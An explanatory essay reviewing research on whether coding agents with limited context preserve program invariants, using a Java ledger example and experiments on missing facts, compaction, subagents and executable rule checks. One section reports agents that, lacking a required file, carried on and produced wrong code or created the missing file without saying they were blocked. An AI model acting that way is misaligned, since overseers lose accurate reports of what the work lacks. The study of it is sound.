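# Can coding agents with limited context preserve a program's global invariants?

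## Program invariants and what a coding agent can see

A coding agent is a language model that completes software tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands in a loop. An invariant is a property that a program must keep true while it runs, such as that a set of accounts adds up or that a shop never sells stock it does not have. Large programs depend on many invariants, and programmers write down only some of them. An agent that edits one file without seeing most of the program can therefore break an invariant that depends on code it never read.

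Programmers had this problem before language models existed, since no person holds a million-line program in mind either. Over several decades, computer scientists developed ways to check a small piece of a program without reading the rest. Those methods are now relevant to how far people can rely on an agent's edits to a program too large for the agent to see whole.

### The agent loop and its context

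*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, details such as the current folder, and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that prints a file. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces a final message.

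The harness, the software around the model, supplies files and tools and controls what text reaches the model. However, the model largely chooses which files to read. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of an agent that fixes failing tests by running them, reading the errors, searching for the relevant source files, reading and editing those files, and running the tests again. If the search misses a file, the agent may not find it in a later step.

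The context is all the text the model can read when it writes. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, that means the conversation so far, the contents of files the agent has opened, the output of commands, and project instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md. Text is measured in tokens, which are fragments of words or code a few characters long. Each model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can process in one call, including its output.

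When a long task fills the context window, the harness replaces the history with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic warns that compaction can drop detailed instructions from early in a conversation, and a new session starts without the old conversation. So an agent may read a rule near the start of a task and no longer have it in context when it makes the edit that the rule governs.

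### A million tokens beside real codebases

Current context windows are large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists one million tokens for the model of that name, released in September 2026. *STRATUM* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) counted the tokens in six open-source projects, including their documentation and configuration. The Linux kernel is far bigger than any of them. *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* (sk) measured it at about 42.6 million lines and 1.6 gigabytes of text, which comes to roughly 380 million tokens at the density found in *STRATUM*.

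| Codebase | Tokens | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra's input limit |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| requests (Python web client) | 0.15 million | 0.16 |
| Flask (Python web framework) | 0.27 million | 0.29 |
| Vue core (JavaScript interface framework) | 1.5 million | 1.6 |
| Redis (in-memory database) | 4.7 million | 5.1 |
| scikit-learn (machine-learning library) | 4.8 million | 5.2 |
| Django (Python web framework) | 6.2 million | 6.7 |
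| Linux kernel 7.2-rc1 | about 380 million | about 410 |

The multiples are approximate, since different models divide text into tokens differently. Small libraries fit whole. Django does not, and Linux is not close.

Even when the code fits, filling the window makes an agent less accurate and more expensive to run. Anthropic's *Context windows* states that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect engineers call context rot, and *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) links the loss to the proportion of irrelevant text. OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input price, from $10 to $20 per million tokens, once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens. A 900,000-token prompt therefore costs about $18 before any discount for cached text, and the agent resends the prompt at every step. *SDAD* (2026), a paper on development from written specifications, gives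 200,000 to 300,000 tokens as the window size for everyday agent work.

A good reply to all this is that an agent rarely needs the whole program. Sehgal and colleagues examined 752 bug-fixing changes in Django, Flask and scikit-learn and found that the median fix edits two files. For Django, those files plus every file directly linked to them by an import (a statement that brings code from one file into another) came to about 115,000 tokens, or 2.7% of the Python code, which fits easily in any current context window. These figures suggest that choosing the right code to include is a bigger problem than the size of the window.

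Knowing what to put in it is hard, though, because the links between files often aren't visible in the code. In a slightly larger sample of 852 changes, Sehgal and colleagues took every pair of files that developers had altered together and looked for a connection that a program could find automatically, such as a chain of imports or a test named after the file it tests. They found none for 47% of the pairs, which they attribute to protocols, mirrored logic and shared conventions. Their sample covers only Python, and their map of imports comes from the latest version of each project, so it may be missing some older links. Still, an agent that follows imports from the file it is editing would not reach a large share of the files that developers changed at the same time.

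Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand, each a separate run of a model on part of the task. Together, the subagents can read a codebase too large for one agent. But each subagent works in its own context and returns a summary to the agent that launched it, so the agent making the edit sees a fact from a distant file only if the summary includes it.

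An agent's view of the code can also go out of date as the agent works. A file in context is a copy made when the agent read it, and the agent's own edits can make that copy wrong. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (2026) describes a less obvious version of the problem, in which a single answer from a code-search tool combines facts from before and after an edit. The answer looks current because its most visible parts reflect the edit.

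### Three kinds of invariant

Strictly, an invariant is a property that must hold in every state of a program's execution, or across every step. A program's state is the set of values it has in memory at a given moment. Suppose a ledger has three accounts, with balances of 50, 30 and 20, and the program stores their total, 100, so that it need not add them up each time someone asks. The invariant is that the stored total equals the sum of the balances. An example of an invariant across steps is that a log of transactions only ever grows. The ledger's invariant can fail briefly during an update. A deposit changes a balance and then the total, so the figures disagree between those two actions, but they must agree again when the deposit finishes, before any other code relies on them.

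Agents also break agreements between files, which programmers commonly call invariants too. If an agent renames a function, every file that imports it must use the new name. Missed renames are easy to catch in many languages because the compiler, the program that translates source code into runnable form, reports each use of the old name. Mismatched data formats are harder to catch. Suppose an agent changes the ledger's files to store balances in cents, but a reporting program elsewhere still reads them as dollars. Both programs run, and every balance in the report is a hundred times too large. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that an edit depends on facts in other files, and its experiments measure what happens when those facts are missing.

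In April 2026, an engineer writing for CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.6 nine real bugs from Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. One repair required a function to pass a particular error up to its caller, and the caller to tolerate that error. Every agent suppressed the error where it arose, which removed the symptom, but the caller never received the information it was designed to receive. The test illustrates the mistake but doesn't establish how often current agents make it, because only one engineer ran it, with five minutes per bug and a model that Anthropic has since replaced.

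Structural rules concern the source code, not its execution. A project may require that code for drawing screens never queries the database directly, or that only certain modules import a particular library. A program that violates such a rule can give correct results on every run, so running it will not expose the violation. The harm comes later, when someone reorganises the database and finds that the screens depended on its layout. A tool that reads the source can find these violations, often with little effort.

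Any of the three can be global, meaning that its truth depends on code or data in several places and no single file shows all of it. This is easy to miss with the ledger, because the balances and the total may be in the same short file. A programmer can read that whole file and find nothing wrong, but whether the balances and the total stay equal depends on all the code, in any file, that can change either of them.

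### An edit that breaks the ledger

Suppose the ledger is written in Java, and an agent receives the request "add a function that closes an account". The first file below already exists, and the agent creates the second.

```java
// Ledger.java
class Ledger {
    Map<String, Integer> balances = new HashMap<>();
    int total = 0;

    void deposit(String name, int amount) {
        balances.merge(name, amount, Integer::sum);
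        total += amount;
    }
}

// AccountClosing.java
class AccountClosing {
    static void close(Ledger ledger, String name) {
        ledger.balances.remove(name);
    }
}
```

The `deposit` function adds the amount to the named account and then to the total. The agent's `close` function only removes the account. If it closes the account holding 20, the remaining balances of 50 and 30 sum to 80, but the stored total is still 100.

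The edit compiles because `balances` exists, code in the second file may use it, and `remove` accepts a name. Nothing in the Java language connects `total` to `balances`, so the compiler treats them as an unrelated number and table in the same class.

The agent then writes a test that creates the three accounts, closes the one holding 20, and checks that the account is gone and the other two remain. The test passes because the function does what the request asked for. Every older test also passes, because those tests predate the function and none of them calls it. An agent could make this edit after a search that showed it the declaration of `balances` but not the line below. Its test doesn't guard against that gap, because the agent wrote the test and the code from the same view of the program.

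The error shows up in a different part of the program. A report that computes the average balance as the total divided by the number of accounts will now print 50 instead of the true average, 40. Whoever investigates will probably start with the report's code, even though that code is correct.

At least two repairs would work. The function could subtract the balance from the total, or refuse to close an account that still holds money. Both preserve the invariant, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the business.

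### Testing and proving

A better test would add up the balances after closing an account and compare the sum with the total. It would catch the fault if the closed account held 20, but not if the account was newly opened, because removing a balance of zero leaves the sum at 100 and the broken function passes. Each test runs the program on particular inputs in a particular order. A test suite therefore covers only a sample of what the program can do, and a property can hold throughout that sample but fail outside it.

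The order of events enlarges the space further. *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (Eisele, 2026) describes an inventory program whose invariant is that stock never becomes negative. The program's first version checks that stock is above zero and then subtracts one. If two customers arrive together when one item is left, both checks can succeed before either subtraction happens, and stock ends at −1. The four actions can happen in six orders, four of which break the invariant. A test that serves one customer at a time never produces those four orders. Eisele also tested the subtraction rule on a thousand generated stock levels, which is a useful check on the arithmetic but cannot detect errors that occur only when two customers are served at once.

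A proof covers all the cases its assumptions allow. The usual method is to show that the invariant holds when the program starts, then show that each operation that begins in *any* state where the invariant holds also ends in a state where it holds. If *T* is the ledger's total and *S* is the sum of the balances, the invariant is *T* = *S*.

- At the start there are no accounts, and *T* and *S* are both 0.
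- A deposit of *x* turns *T* into *T* + *x* and *S* into *S* + *x*, so the two stay equal whatever *x* is.
- Closing an account with balance *b* turns *S* into *S* − *b* and leaves *T* alone, so the two stay equal only if *b* is 0.

The third step fails, and nobody has to think of the account holding 20 to see that. The failed step also shows the exact condition under which the agent's function is safe.

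Software can do this kind of checking. Eisele used TLC, a tool that explores every reachable state of a small model of a program, and Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. Both tools check formal definitions, so a person must still judge whether those definitions match the Java code and the application's purpose. Tests are still useful, partly because they run the actual program.

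The proof also shows where knowledge of the whole program matters, because its second part covers *every* operation that can change a balance or the total, wherever it is in the codebase. By adding `close`, the agent added a case to the proof, and it could not have handled that case correctly without learning that the total had to match the balances. That fact fits in one sentence. The agent did not need the other several million tokens, provided that it saw that sentence and that no other property, recorded in another file, also depended on the accounts.

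## How a missing fact becomes a broken invariant

The agent that wrote `close` did not know that the ledger's total had to match its balances. Mohammadi and colleagues propose a general explanation for edits like this one and tested it by taking facts away from agents and counting the errors.

### Counting the facts an edit lacks

In their account every edit requires a set of facts, such as the name of a function, the value a test expects, or a rule about how two files must agree. An agent can get a fact in two ways. Either it is in context, having come from a file the agent opened or from the harness, or the model memorised it in training. The number of required facts available from neither is the edit's coherence debt:

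D(e) = |C(e) ∖ (R ∪ K)|

Here C(e) is the set of facts that edit *e* requires, R is the set of facts in context when the agent writes, and K is the set the model memorised. The formula gives the number of facts in C(e) that are in neither R nor K.

For the ledger edit, a simple reckoning puts three facts in C(e):

- `balances` maps account names to amounts. The agent's search turned up that line, so the fact is in R.
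- Java's `remove` deletes the entry for a given name. Models learn this from the large amount of Java in their training data, so it is in K.
- `total` must equal the sum of the balances. This is in neither.

The debt is therefore 1.

The count depends on the programmer's intended solution. If `close` refuses to remove an account that still holds money, the agent doesn't need to change the total, but it must know how callers expect a refusal to be reported. It is also unclear how to count the rule if the agent has read `deposit`, which changes the total along with the balance and so implies the rule without stating it. Mohammadi and colleagues avoid this problem by writing most of their test tasks themselves, so they know the required facts in advance. They also note that an agent with zero debt has every required fact but can still make a mistake in the edit.

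### Taking facts away and giving them back

For their first experiment, they invented four programming libraries, in Rust, Go, Python and JavaScript, and asked models to move small programs from version 1 of each library to version 2. Each migration had 12 requirements that a script could check. Because the libraries were fictional, no model could have memorised their rules. In the "closed-book" trials, the models also had only a description of the change, with no files or tools, so both R and K were close to empty. No model met any requirement in 154 such trials. When the researchers put the change log and the source files in the prompt, the models met at least 9 of the 12 requirements in 299 of 300 trials, and all 12 in 213.

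A model can't be expected to guess invented names, and Mohammadi and colleagues treat the result as a calibration of their scale. The scripts checked the code for particular markers, which can give credit for imitation, but most of the output closely matched the researchers' handwritten migrations.

The effect of memorised facts was clearer in a migration of Pydantic, a widely used Python library for checking data. In closed-book trials, 32 of 36 passed the same 53 of 79 tests. The researchers then renamed everything in the library without changing its behaviour, and 66 of 70 trials, across seven model families from different companies, passed the same 24 tests and failed the other 55. Models that learned from similar text seem to have similar gaps, and in this experiment, having another company's model check the work would have caught almost nothing.

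The same dependence on memory appears in real projects. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) rewrote the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, so that the code looked different but did the same thing. The share of tasks that agents solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Agents also took more steps, and they spent over four-fifths of the extra steps exploring the code and locating the right place in it. An agent that does well on a famous open-source project may therefore do worse on a company's private code, where K holds much less.

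The most precise experiment varied the number of missing facts. Each task had eight independent groups of three files. The files in a group all depended on one secret number, which the agent had to copy as a literal value because the task forbade importing it. Four tests checked each group. The researchers withheld the number for some groups, either by deleting the file that held it or by replacing that file with a stub of the same length, and ran six trials for each number of missing facts.

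| Facts withheld (of 8) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Median tests passed (of 32) | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

Each missing fact caused exactly the four tests that relied on it to fail, whether or not there was still a file to open. Failures grew linearly with missing facts partly because the groups in this design share nothing, so an error in one cannot affect another. If the ledger's total were wrong, every report that uses it would be wrong too, so one missing fact there could break far more than one function.

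### Distance and long sessions

A fact might be in context but too far back for the model to use. To test this, Mohammadi and colleagues supplied the secret number, added irrelevant filler, and then gave the instruction that required the number. An agent using Claude Sonnet solved 24 of 24 tasks at every filler length, up to 128,000 characters, and 0 of 24 when the number was missing. Two other models, working without tools, did as well with up to 200,000 characters of filler.

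This result is encouraging for people who put instructions at the top of a long prompt, but the test was easy. Nearly every trial with the number supplied succeeded, so the experiment could only have detected a large effect. Also, 128,000 characters is only about 30,000 tokens, a small part of a million-token window. Anthropic's warning that recall degrades as context grows may still hold in longer contexts, or when the surrounding text is more confusing than filler.

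A longer test gave the agent sixteen rules once, in a single document, followed by as many as 96 unrelated programming tasks, one at a time. Over seven trials the agent obeyed all sixteen rules at every point without rereading them, while its context grew to roughly 140,000 tokens. The researchers call these rules invariants, but they are structural rules in the sense used here, because a script checked them by examining the text of the code. Following a coding convention in each new file is easier than recognizing that a new function invalidates a total kept elsewhere. The rules also never left the context, so the trials don't test what happens after compaction. In other experiments, discussed in the next section, agents' performance drops as structural requirements accumulate.

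### Guessing instead of stopping

An agent that lacks a fact would help an overseer most by saying so, because the overseer could then supply the fact before the edit went in. Mohammadi and colleagues deleted all eight files that held secret numbers and recorded what each agent did.

| Harness | Model | Said it was blocked | Carried on without the file | Created the missing file |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
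| Claude Code | Opus | 8 of 8 | none | none |
| Claude Code | Fable | 6 of 8 | 2 | none |
| Claude Code | Sonnet | 2 of 8 | 6 | none |
| Claude Code | Haiku | 1 of 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5 | 0 of 8 | 8 | none |
| opencode | GLM-5.2 | 0 of 6 | 6 | none |

Opus stopped every time, while GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 confidently produced a wrong migration every time. Six or eight trials is few, but a separate run of 96 trials with Haiku gave a rate of 13.5%, close to the one in eight here. Newer models may behave differently. Each company's model also ran in a different harness, which may explain some of the gap between companies.

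Even Opus's perfect score may not carry over to the ledger. In these trials, the instructions called for a value from a file that did not exist, so the agent discovered that the value was missing. The agent that wrote `close` had no missing file to alert it to a rule about the total, and it could not report lacking a rule it did not suspect existed.

### Splitting coupled work among subagents

When an agent splits a task among subagents, each subagent has only some of the facts. On a migration whose parts depended closely on one another, Codex succeeded in 2 of 6 runs when it split the work and in 3 of 3 when a single agent did everything. Claude Code succeeded in 1 of 6 runs with subagents and 1 of 3 without them. On a set of twelve unrelated fixes, both succeeded in every run with or without subagents, and Claude Code finished 30% faster with them.

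The pattern fits the theory, since a subagent can break a rule that only another subagent has read. But each condition had only three to six runs, so the pattern could also be chance, and Mohammadi and colleagues call these results exploratory. The results concern the information each subagent has as it writes, which is a separate problem from merging parallel edits.

### A score that predicted nothing on real bugs

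Outside their own tasks, the researchers could not observe which facts an edit required. Instead, for each file an agent edited, they measured the share of its import-connected files that the agent had read shortly before. If the theory carried over in this form, successful runs should have had higher scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a successful run scored higher than a failed one about 49% of the time, which is no better than chance.

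Mohammadi and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may know these popular projects from training, so they can succeed without reading much. Imports may also be a poor guide to what an edit depends on. In the tasks the researchers built themselves, where they knew the true dependencies, import links covered only 40% of those dependencies. At first, the score also gave credit for reading files the agent had made up. It was perfect even when every required fact was missing, until the researchers excluded those files.

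The experiments are strong evidence that missing facts cause failures in synthetic tasks, most of which are migrations. They don't show how many failures missing facts cause in ordinary software work. Studies of how agents look for code in real projects provide better evidence on that.

### Finding the right code in real projects

For *ContextBench* (2026), developers marked the code needed to resolve 1,136 issues in 66 projects. They checked their work by testing whether a model given only the marked code could produce a fix that passed the tests. Four models then worked on 500 of the harder issues. They opened 59% to 72% of the files they needed but read only 31% to 61% of the needed lines. Models that covered more of the needed code tended to solve more issues. All four also looked at relevant code that they failed to use in the final fix. The models date from 2025, and the benchmark favours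 issues with large, scattered changes, so current agents probably do better on everyday bugs.

In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, Qin and Xie (2026) gave agents built on somewhat newer OpenAI models 287 search tasks, such as finding the cause of a failed test. In 27% to 35% of the tasks, the agent opened none of the files marked as relevant, though some of those agents may have found useful unmarked files. In another part of the benchmark, the one closest to the ledger problem, the task is to find which other files a given edit affects. Qin and Xie tested only search methods on this part, not agents, and the best method did about as well as one that always ranks the first affected file third or fourth.

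CNCF's Kubernetes test compared three ways of finding code for the same nine bugs: an index that returned snippets, ordinary file search, and the two combined. With all three, agents often found the right files but then stopped too early. On one bug, the agent with only the index corrected one sorting routine but missed a second that needed the same change. On another, all three agents fixed the main fault but left out required changes in a connected file. The five-minute time limit explains little of this, because only one of the 27 sessions reached it. When the bug report named the file, the function and the expected behaviour, all three agents did well.

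Other researchers doubt that missing information is the main problem. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,758 agent runs and found that when the more capable models failed on SWE-bench Verified, they had usually edited the right functions but written the wrong code. This pattern accounted for 60% to 69% of those models' failures in two of the three harnesses. In five cases the agent wrote a fix identical to the human one and later overwrote it, so it had the facts it needed. On a benchmark covering four programming languages, however, about 60% of GPT-5's failures came from not reaching the right files or functions.

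However, their measure counts only the functions that the human fix changed, so it doesn't show whether the agent had read the other code that those functions depend on. An agent that put `close` in the right file but forgot the total would count as having reached the right code and written a bad edit. Some of the failures that Kim and colleagues attribute to poor editing could therefore be due to missing facts, but how many can't be determined from their data.

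*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested the remedy directly by running two agents on 17 real tasks, with and without the project's own instruction file. Claude Code passed 53% of runs without the file and 56% with it, while Codex passed 59% without it and 57% with it. Khatri attributed the near misses to lapses in engineering skill, such as a bug in an otherwise complete optimisation. The study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Khatri estimated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement. And an instruction file of a few hundred words helps only if it contains the fact the task needs.

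The kind of information matters as well. In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave agents correct answers to questions they would normally have to investigate, one type at a time. Every type raised the success rate. A test that reproduces the bug helped most, more than being told exactly where to edit. Those tests also decided whether the agent had succeeded, which inflates their value. Still, the result fits the ledger, where the agent knew where to put its function but had no statement of what had to stay true.

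### Would longer contexts or better search solve it?

According to Sehgal and colleagues, context windows grew from 2,000 to a million tokens in four years. Another increase of that size would fit all of Linux in one prompt. In the filler experiments, a supplied fact worked as well from far away in the context as from nearby. If that holds generally, an agent with the whole program in its context should never miss a fact that is written in the code. This argument is reasonable, and it may turn out to be mostly right for written facts.

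An agent chooses which files to read into its context, so it can miss one it needs even when there is plenty of room. In *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, Paipuru (2026) ran Claude Code on a web application of about 3,500 lines, which would fit in a current context window many times over. Some tasks involved files that had no words in common with the request. For example, adding a logging parameter to a base class also required a change in a file that creates objects of that class. On these tasks the agent opened 76% of the files it needed. Giving it a list of files ranked by keyword raised this only to 78%, while giving it a tool that showed which files import or use one another raised it to 99%.

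So better search can help a lot where the program contains a link to follow. The 99% somewhat overstates the tool's effect, because Paipuru also strengthened the instruction to use it. Agents ignored the tool in all 30 runs on the tasks it was designed for, where chains of imports connected the files. The measure also counts files opened, even if the resulting edit was wrong.

Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases* makes a stronger case for search, with data from 1,281 runs. Search tools raised agents' average score by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1 on projects of 400,000 to 2 million lines, but lowered it by 0.08 on smaller projects. In one task, the agent without search tools changed two of the seven files that needed changing, while the agent with them found all seven. Sourcegraph sells code search, so these figures deserve some caution, but they agree in direction with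 Paipuru's.

Neither remedy helps when the fact isn't anywhere the agent can look. When Mohammadi and colleagues withheld half of the required facts, five combinations of model and harness all lost about half their score, even though some read more than ten times as many tokens as others.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

Many of the facts that matter in a large program are implicit in it but not written down. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent programming tasks in specialised projects, and it solved 19% of them. When they gave it the source of every function that the correct solution used, it still solved only about 23%. In one task, the agent had to set up a question-answering system. Its code ran without errors but failed every test because it broke two rules that no file stated. The program must wrap stored documents in the same template that it applies to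 users' questions, so that the two can be compared, and the new component must register itself in a shared directory where other components would look for it. The agent's record showed no sign that it suspected either rule.

The code contained evidence of both agreements. Another part of the program applied the template to questions, and other components looked things up in the directory. A careful reader could also infer the ledger's rule from `deposit`, which updates both figures. With a longer context, the model would see all the evidence, but it would still have to notice the pattern and recognize that it applied to the current edit.

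Models can find a codebase's unstated rules to some extent when asked. In *Theory of Code Space* (2026), agents explored a codebase and reported the architectural rules it appeared to follow. With improved prompts and lenient marking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.78 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and invented rules. Jiang and colleagues' system has an agent practise by rewriting existing functions, compares the results with the originals, and saves a note about each difference for later tasks. It solved 17% more tasks, in relative terms, than the best rival method. But an agent told only to add a function has no particular reason to look for unstated rules.

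Some facts are not in the code. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moved an old business system to newer technology. The agent carried over the rules that the old code enforced with explicit checks, but it missed a rule against deleting certain codes, some of which the program loaded from its database at startup. The choice between the two repairs to `close` also depends on a fact of this kind. If no code has ever closed an account, an agent can't infer the answer from the code, however long its context window is, so somebody who knows the answer has to write it down.

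Writing a fact down strongly affects what agents do. Mohammadi and colleagues set up projects in which a written standard contradicted the existing code, for example on whether to store money as whole cents. In all 39 trials the agents followed the document, even when it called for the worse practice and the code used the better one. In a further experiment the code always used the better practice and only the document changed. Agents followed the better practice 100% of the time with a correct standard, 33% with no standard, and 0% with a standard that called for the worse practice.

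These agents picked up a convention only weakly from code alone (the middle figure), and they did worse with an out-of-date standard than with none (the last figure). Suppose the ledger's instruction file still described reports as adding up the balances on demand, which was true until someone introduced the stored total. An agent that trusted the file would have no reason to update `total` when closing an account, even with `deposit` in its context.

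## Written project rules and the automatic checks that enforce them

Agents usually follow a written standard, so the cheapest remedy for a missing fact is to write it down where every agent will read it. The usual place is a text file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness puts into context at the start of each session. The ledger's file might contain this line:

> Only code in Ledger.java may change `balances`.

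This structural rule doesn't mention the total, but an agent that followed it would have written `close` in Ledger.java, next to `deposit`, and would probably have noticed that `deposit` updates both the balance and the total. The rule is also easier to enforce than the invariant, because a program can search the source code for violations after every change.

### How well agents follow a written rule

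Without a written rule, agents copy the code nearest to their edit. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, asked four agents to extend a small web application in which either of two styles would work, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. When all the existing code used the style that agents didn't choose by default, they switched to it in 359 of 360 trials. Agents adopted a style in 96% of trials when three example files were in the part of the program they were extending, but in only 4% when the three files were in a neighbouring part and contradicted the nearby code.

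When a one-sentence rule in the instruction file conflicted with the style of the existing code, agents almost always followed the rule. In four open-source projects whose code used one style, agents produced working code in the other style in 117 of 120 trials with a rule and in none of 120 without one. An example of the desired style was less reliable. In the small application, it worked in 38 of 60 trials, compared with 59 of 60 for a written rule that explicitly took priority over existing code.

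These trials tested one simple rule at a time, but real instruction files are messier. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) examined the files of 100 popular projects. It found that 62% repeated rules that a linter (a program that checks source code for style and simple errors) already enforces. By its threshold of 200 lines, 42% were too long, and some files contained contradictory instructions.

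A project file is a better place for a rule than the conversation. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a test of agents over many successive requests, found that agents followed rules in project files more consistently than rules users gave in messages. Agents also had more trouble when a user changed a rule than when the user added a new one.

### Constraint decay

Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, measured how coding agents perform as structural requirements accumulate. In each of 80 tasks, an agent had to build the same web service for articles and comments from an empty folder. A formal description fixed the service's interface, so the same 291 test assertions applied to every version. The tasks used eight web frameworks (libraries that handle requests from browsers and other programs) and imposed up to three further requirements: code in four layers with imports running in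 one direction, a particular database, and a particular library for accessing it.

| Requirements beyond the framework | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Average share of assertions passed | 78% | 67% | 53% | 49% |

These averages cover the eight model-harness combinations that passed more than half the assertions when no requirements were added. They fall 30 percentage points from the first column to the last. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites the drop as 27 points, but Dente and colleagues give 30 in both their May 2026 preprint and the abstract of the version they presented at the COLM conference in October.

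Agents forgetting rules as the list grows explains little of the fall in scores. Dente and colleagues gave a run zero if it broke a structural requirement, but without that penalty the fall is still 28 points, so nearly all of it came from programs that worked less well, whether or not they followed the rules. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19 points on average and requiring SQLite by 14, while the layers lowered them by 9 and the access library made almost no difference. Part of the fall therefore reflects harder work, since a program that must use a real database has more ways to fail than one that can store its data however it likes.

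Twenty further tasks used existing versions of the service, which already had the layers, the database and the access library. The researchers removed a feature from each, and the agent had to infer the project's conventions and rebuild it. The best combination of model and harness, GPT-5.2 in OpenHands, fully succeeded in 55% of attempts, though OpenAI has released better models since. These tasks had no unconstrained version for comparison, so they don't show how much of the difficulty came from the structure.

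The more rules an agent has to follow, the more likely it is to break at least one, even if each rule is easy. An agent that satisfies each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others, will satisfy all of ten requirements about 60% of the time and all of forty about 13% of the time. In *ANCHOR* (2026), between the tasks with the fewest linked requirements and those with the most, the share of runs that met every requirement fell from 9.4% to 2.7% in one harness and from 11.2% to 4.2% in another. This compounding of small failure rates could explain much of that fall. It is also a reason to tell an agent which rule it has just broken, so that it can fix that one.

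### When a rule does not match the code

A check needs a correct rule to enforce. Ghimire and Damian compared 3,602 instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects with the code they describe. They estimate that 2.2% of the statements about where files and folders are located were wrong, close to the 3.5% they found in README files, which people write for other people.

Rules about what each part of the code may import were much less reliable. Of the 184 rules that Ghimire and Damian could test, 33 (18%) were already broken by the project's own code on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. For 26 of the 33, every offending import was older than the project's first instruction file. One file forbade a data-format library in business code that already imported it in 107 places. Several others described an unfinished move away from an old library.

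Here the code is out of date, whereas in Mohammadi and colleagues' experiments the written standard was. An agent can't easily tell which case it is in. The trials by Zhu and colleagues suggest a partial answer for unfinished migrations, because agents ignored the contrary examples once a rule explicitly took priority over them. The automatic check also has to allow for a migration. If it reports all 107 old imports on every change, people will stop reading its output, so it should use a list of known exceptions and report only new violations.

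### Does agent-written code decay faster?

Automatic checks would be more urgent if agents routinely damaged the structure of projects, but the evidence on whether they do is conflicting. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) had agents extend their own programs as new requirements arrived, in 36 problems with 196 steps in total. Redundant code grew and complexity became concentrated in fewer places, both faster than in the histories of a sample of maintained Python projects. Asking for better code in the prompt improved the starting quality but did not stop the decline.

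*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) followed 151 established Java projects and found no evidence that adopting agents made their architecture worse over six months. The projects gained code without a proportional increase in architectural smells, which are structural flaws such as circular dependencies between modules.

Ghimire and Damian counted violations of written rules. Once a rule existed, 5 of 1,728 agent-assisted changes to the code it covered broke it (0.29%), compared with 9 of 5,752 other changes (0.16%). With only 14 violations, the difference could be chance. Some of the other changes probably involved agents that left no visible trace.

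These results are compatible because the settings differ. The agents in *SlopCodeBench* worked alone on new programs, while the Java projects had maintainers and existing code that agents hadn't written. I would not expect an unsupervised agent to keep a program tidy over many changes, but nobody has shown that the same decline occurs in well-maintained projects, and six months may be too short to see it. Neither study counts broken invariants. The faulty `close` function adds one line of simple code and no circular dependency, so it would barely change either study's measurements.

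### From a sentence to an executable check

Turning rules into checks seems to help agents more than text alone. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) cites a system named CodeSpec, with which 71.8% of complex tasks passed when the description of the architecture was executable, against 43.8% when it was text. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes how to produce such checks from an ordinary instruction file:

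1. A program splits the file at its headings and keeps the headings with each instruction. Otherwise "Use pytest", written under "Backend" and "Testing", would look like a rule for the whole project.
2. A language model rewrites the instruction so that it makes sense alone, in this case as a rule about backend tests.
3. The model sorts the rule by what a check must examine: the commands an agent runs, patterns in the source code, the project's imports and folders, or a design principle that requires judgement.
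4. For every kind except design principles, a coding agent writes a short Python program that tests the rule. It tries the program on samples and revises it if it seems to raise false alarms. Developers can read and edit the result before using it.
5. The checks run as the agent works. A small program intercepts forbidden commands before they start, and violations in the code go back to the agent with the rule and the location. For design principles, a language model reviews the change and can only issue a warning.

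ContextCov interprets vague instructions strictly. For example, given the instruction "Use pnpm", which refers to a package manager, it blocks three other package managers throughout the project. Sharma accepts the false alarms this causes because a developer can correct them, whereas nobody may notice a missed violation.

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug reports from 12 Python projects. The projects' code predated instruction files, so a model wrote one for each project from its existing documentation and settings. ContextCov turned these files into 788 checks. When Sharma ran the checks on the existing code, human reviewers judged about 83% of a sample of the reported violations to be real.

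An agent running GPT-5.2 finished 67.0% of tasks with no violations when it had only the instruction file, and 88.3% when it also got up to five rounds of feedback from the checks. This comparison favours ContextCov because it used the same checks for feedback and scoring. If a check didn't match its rule, the agent still got credit for passing it. On the projects' own tests, which are a more independent measure, the agent fixed 57.3% of the bugs with the checks and 53.0% without them. This small gain suggests that enforcing rules needn't make agents worse at the task itself.

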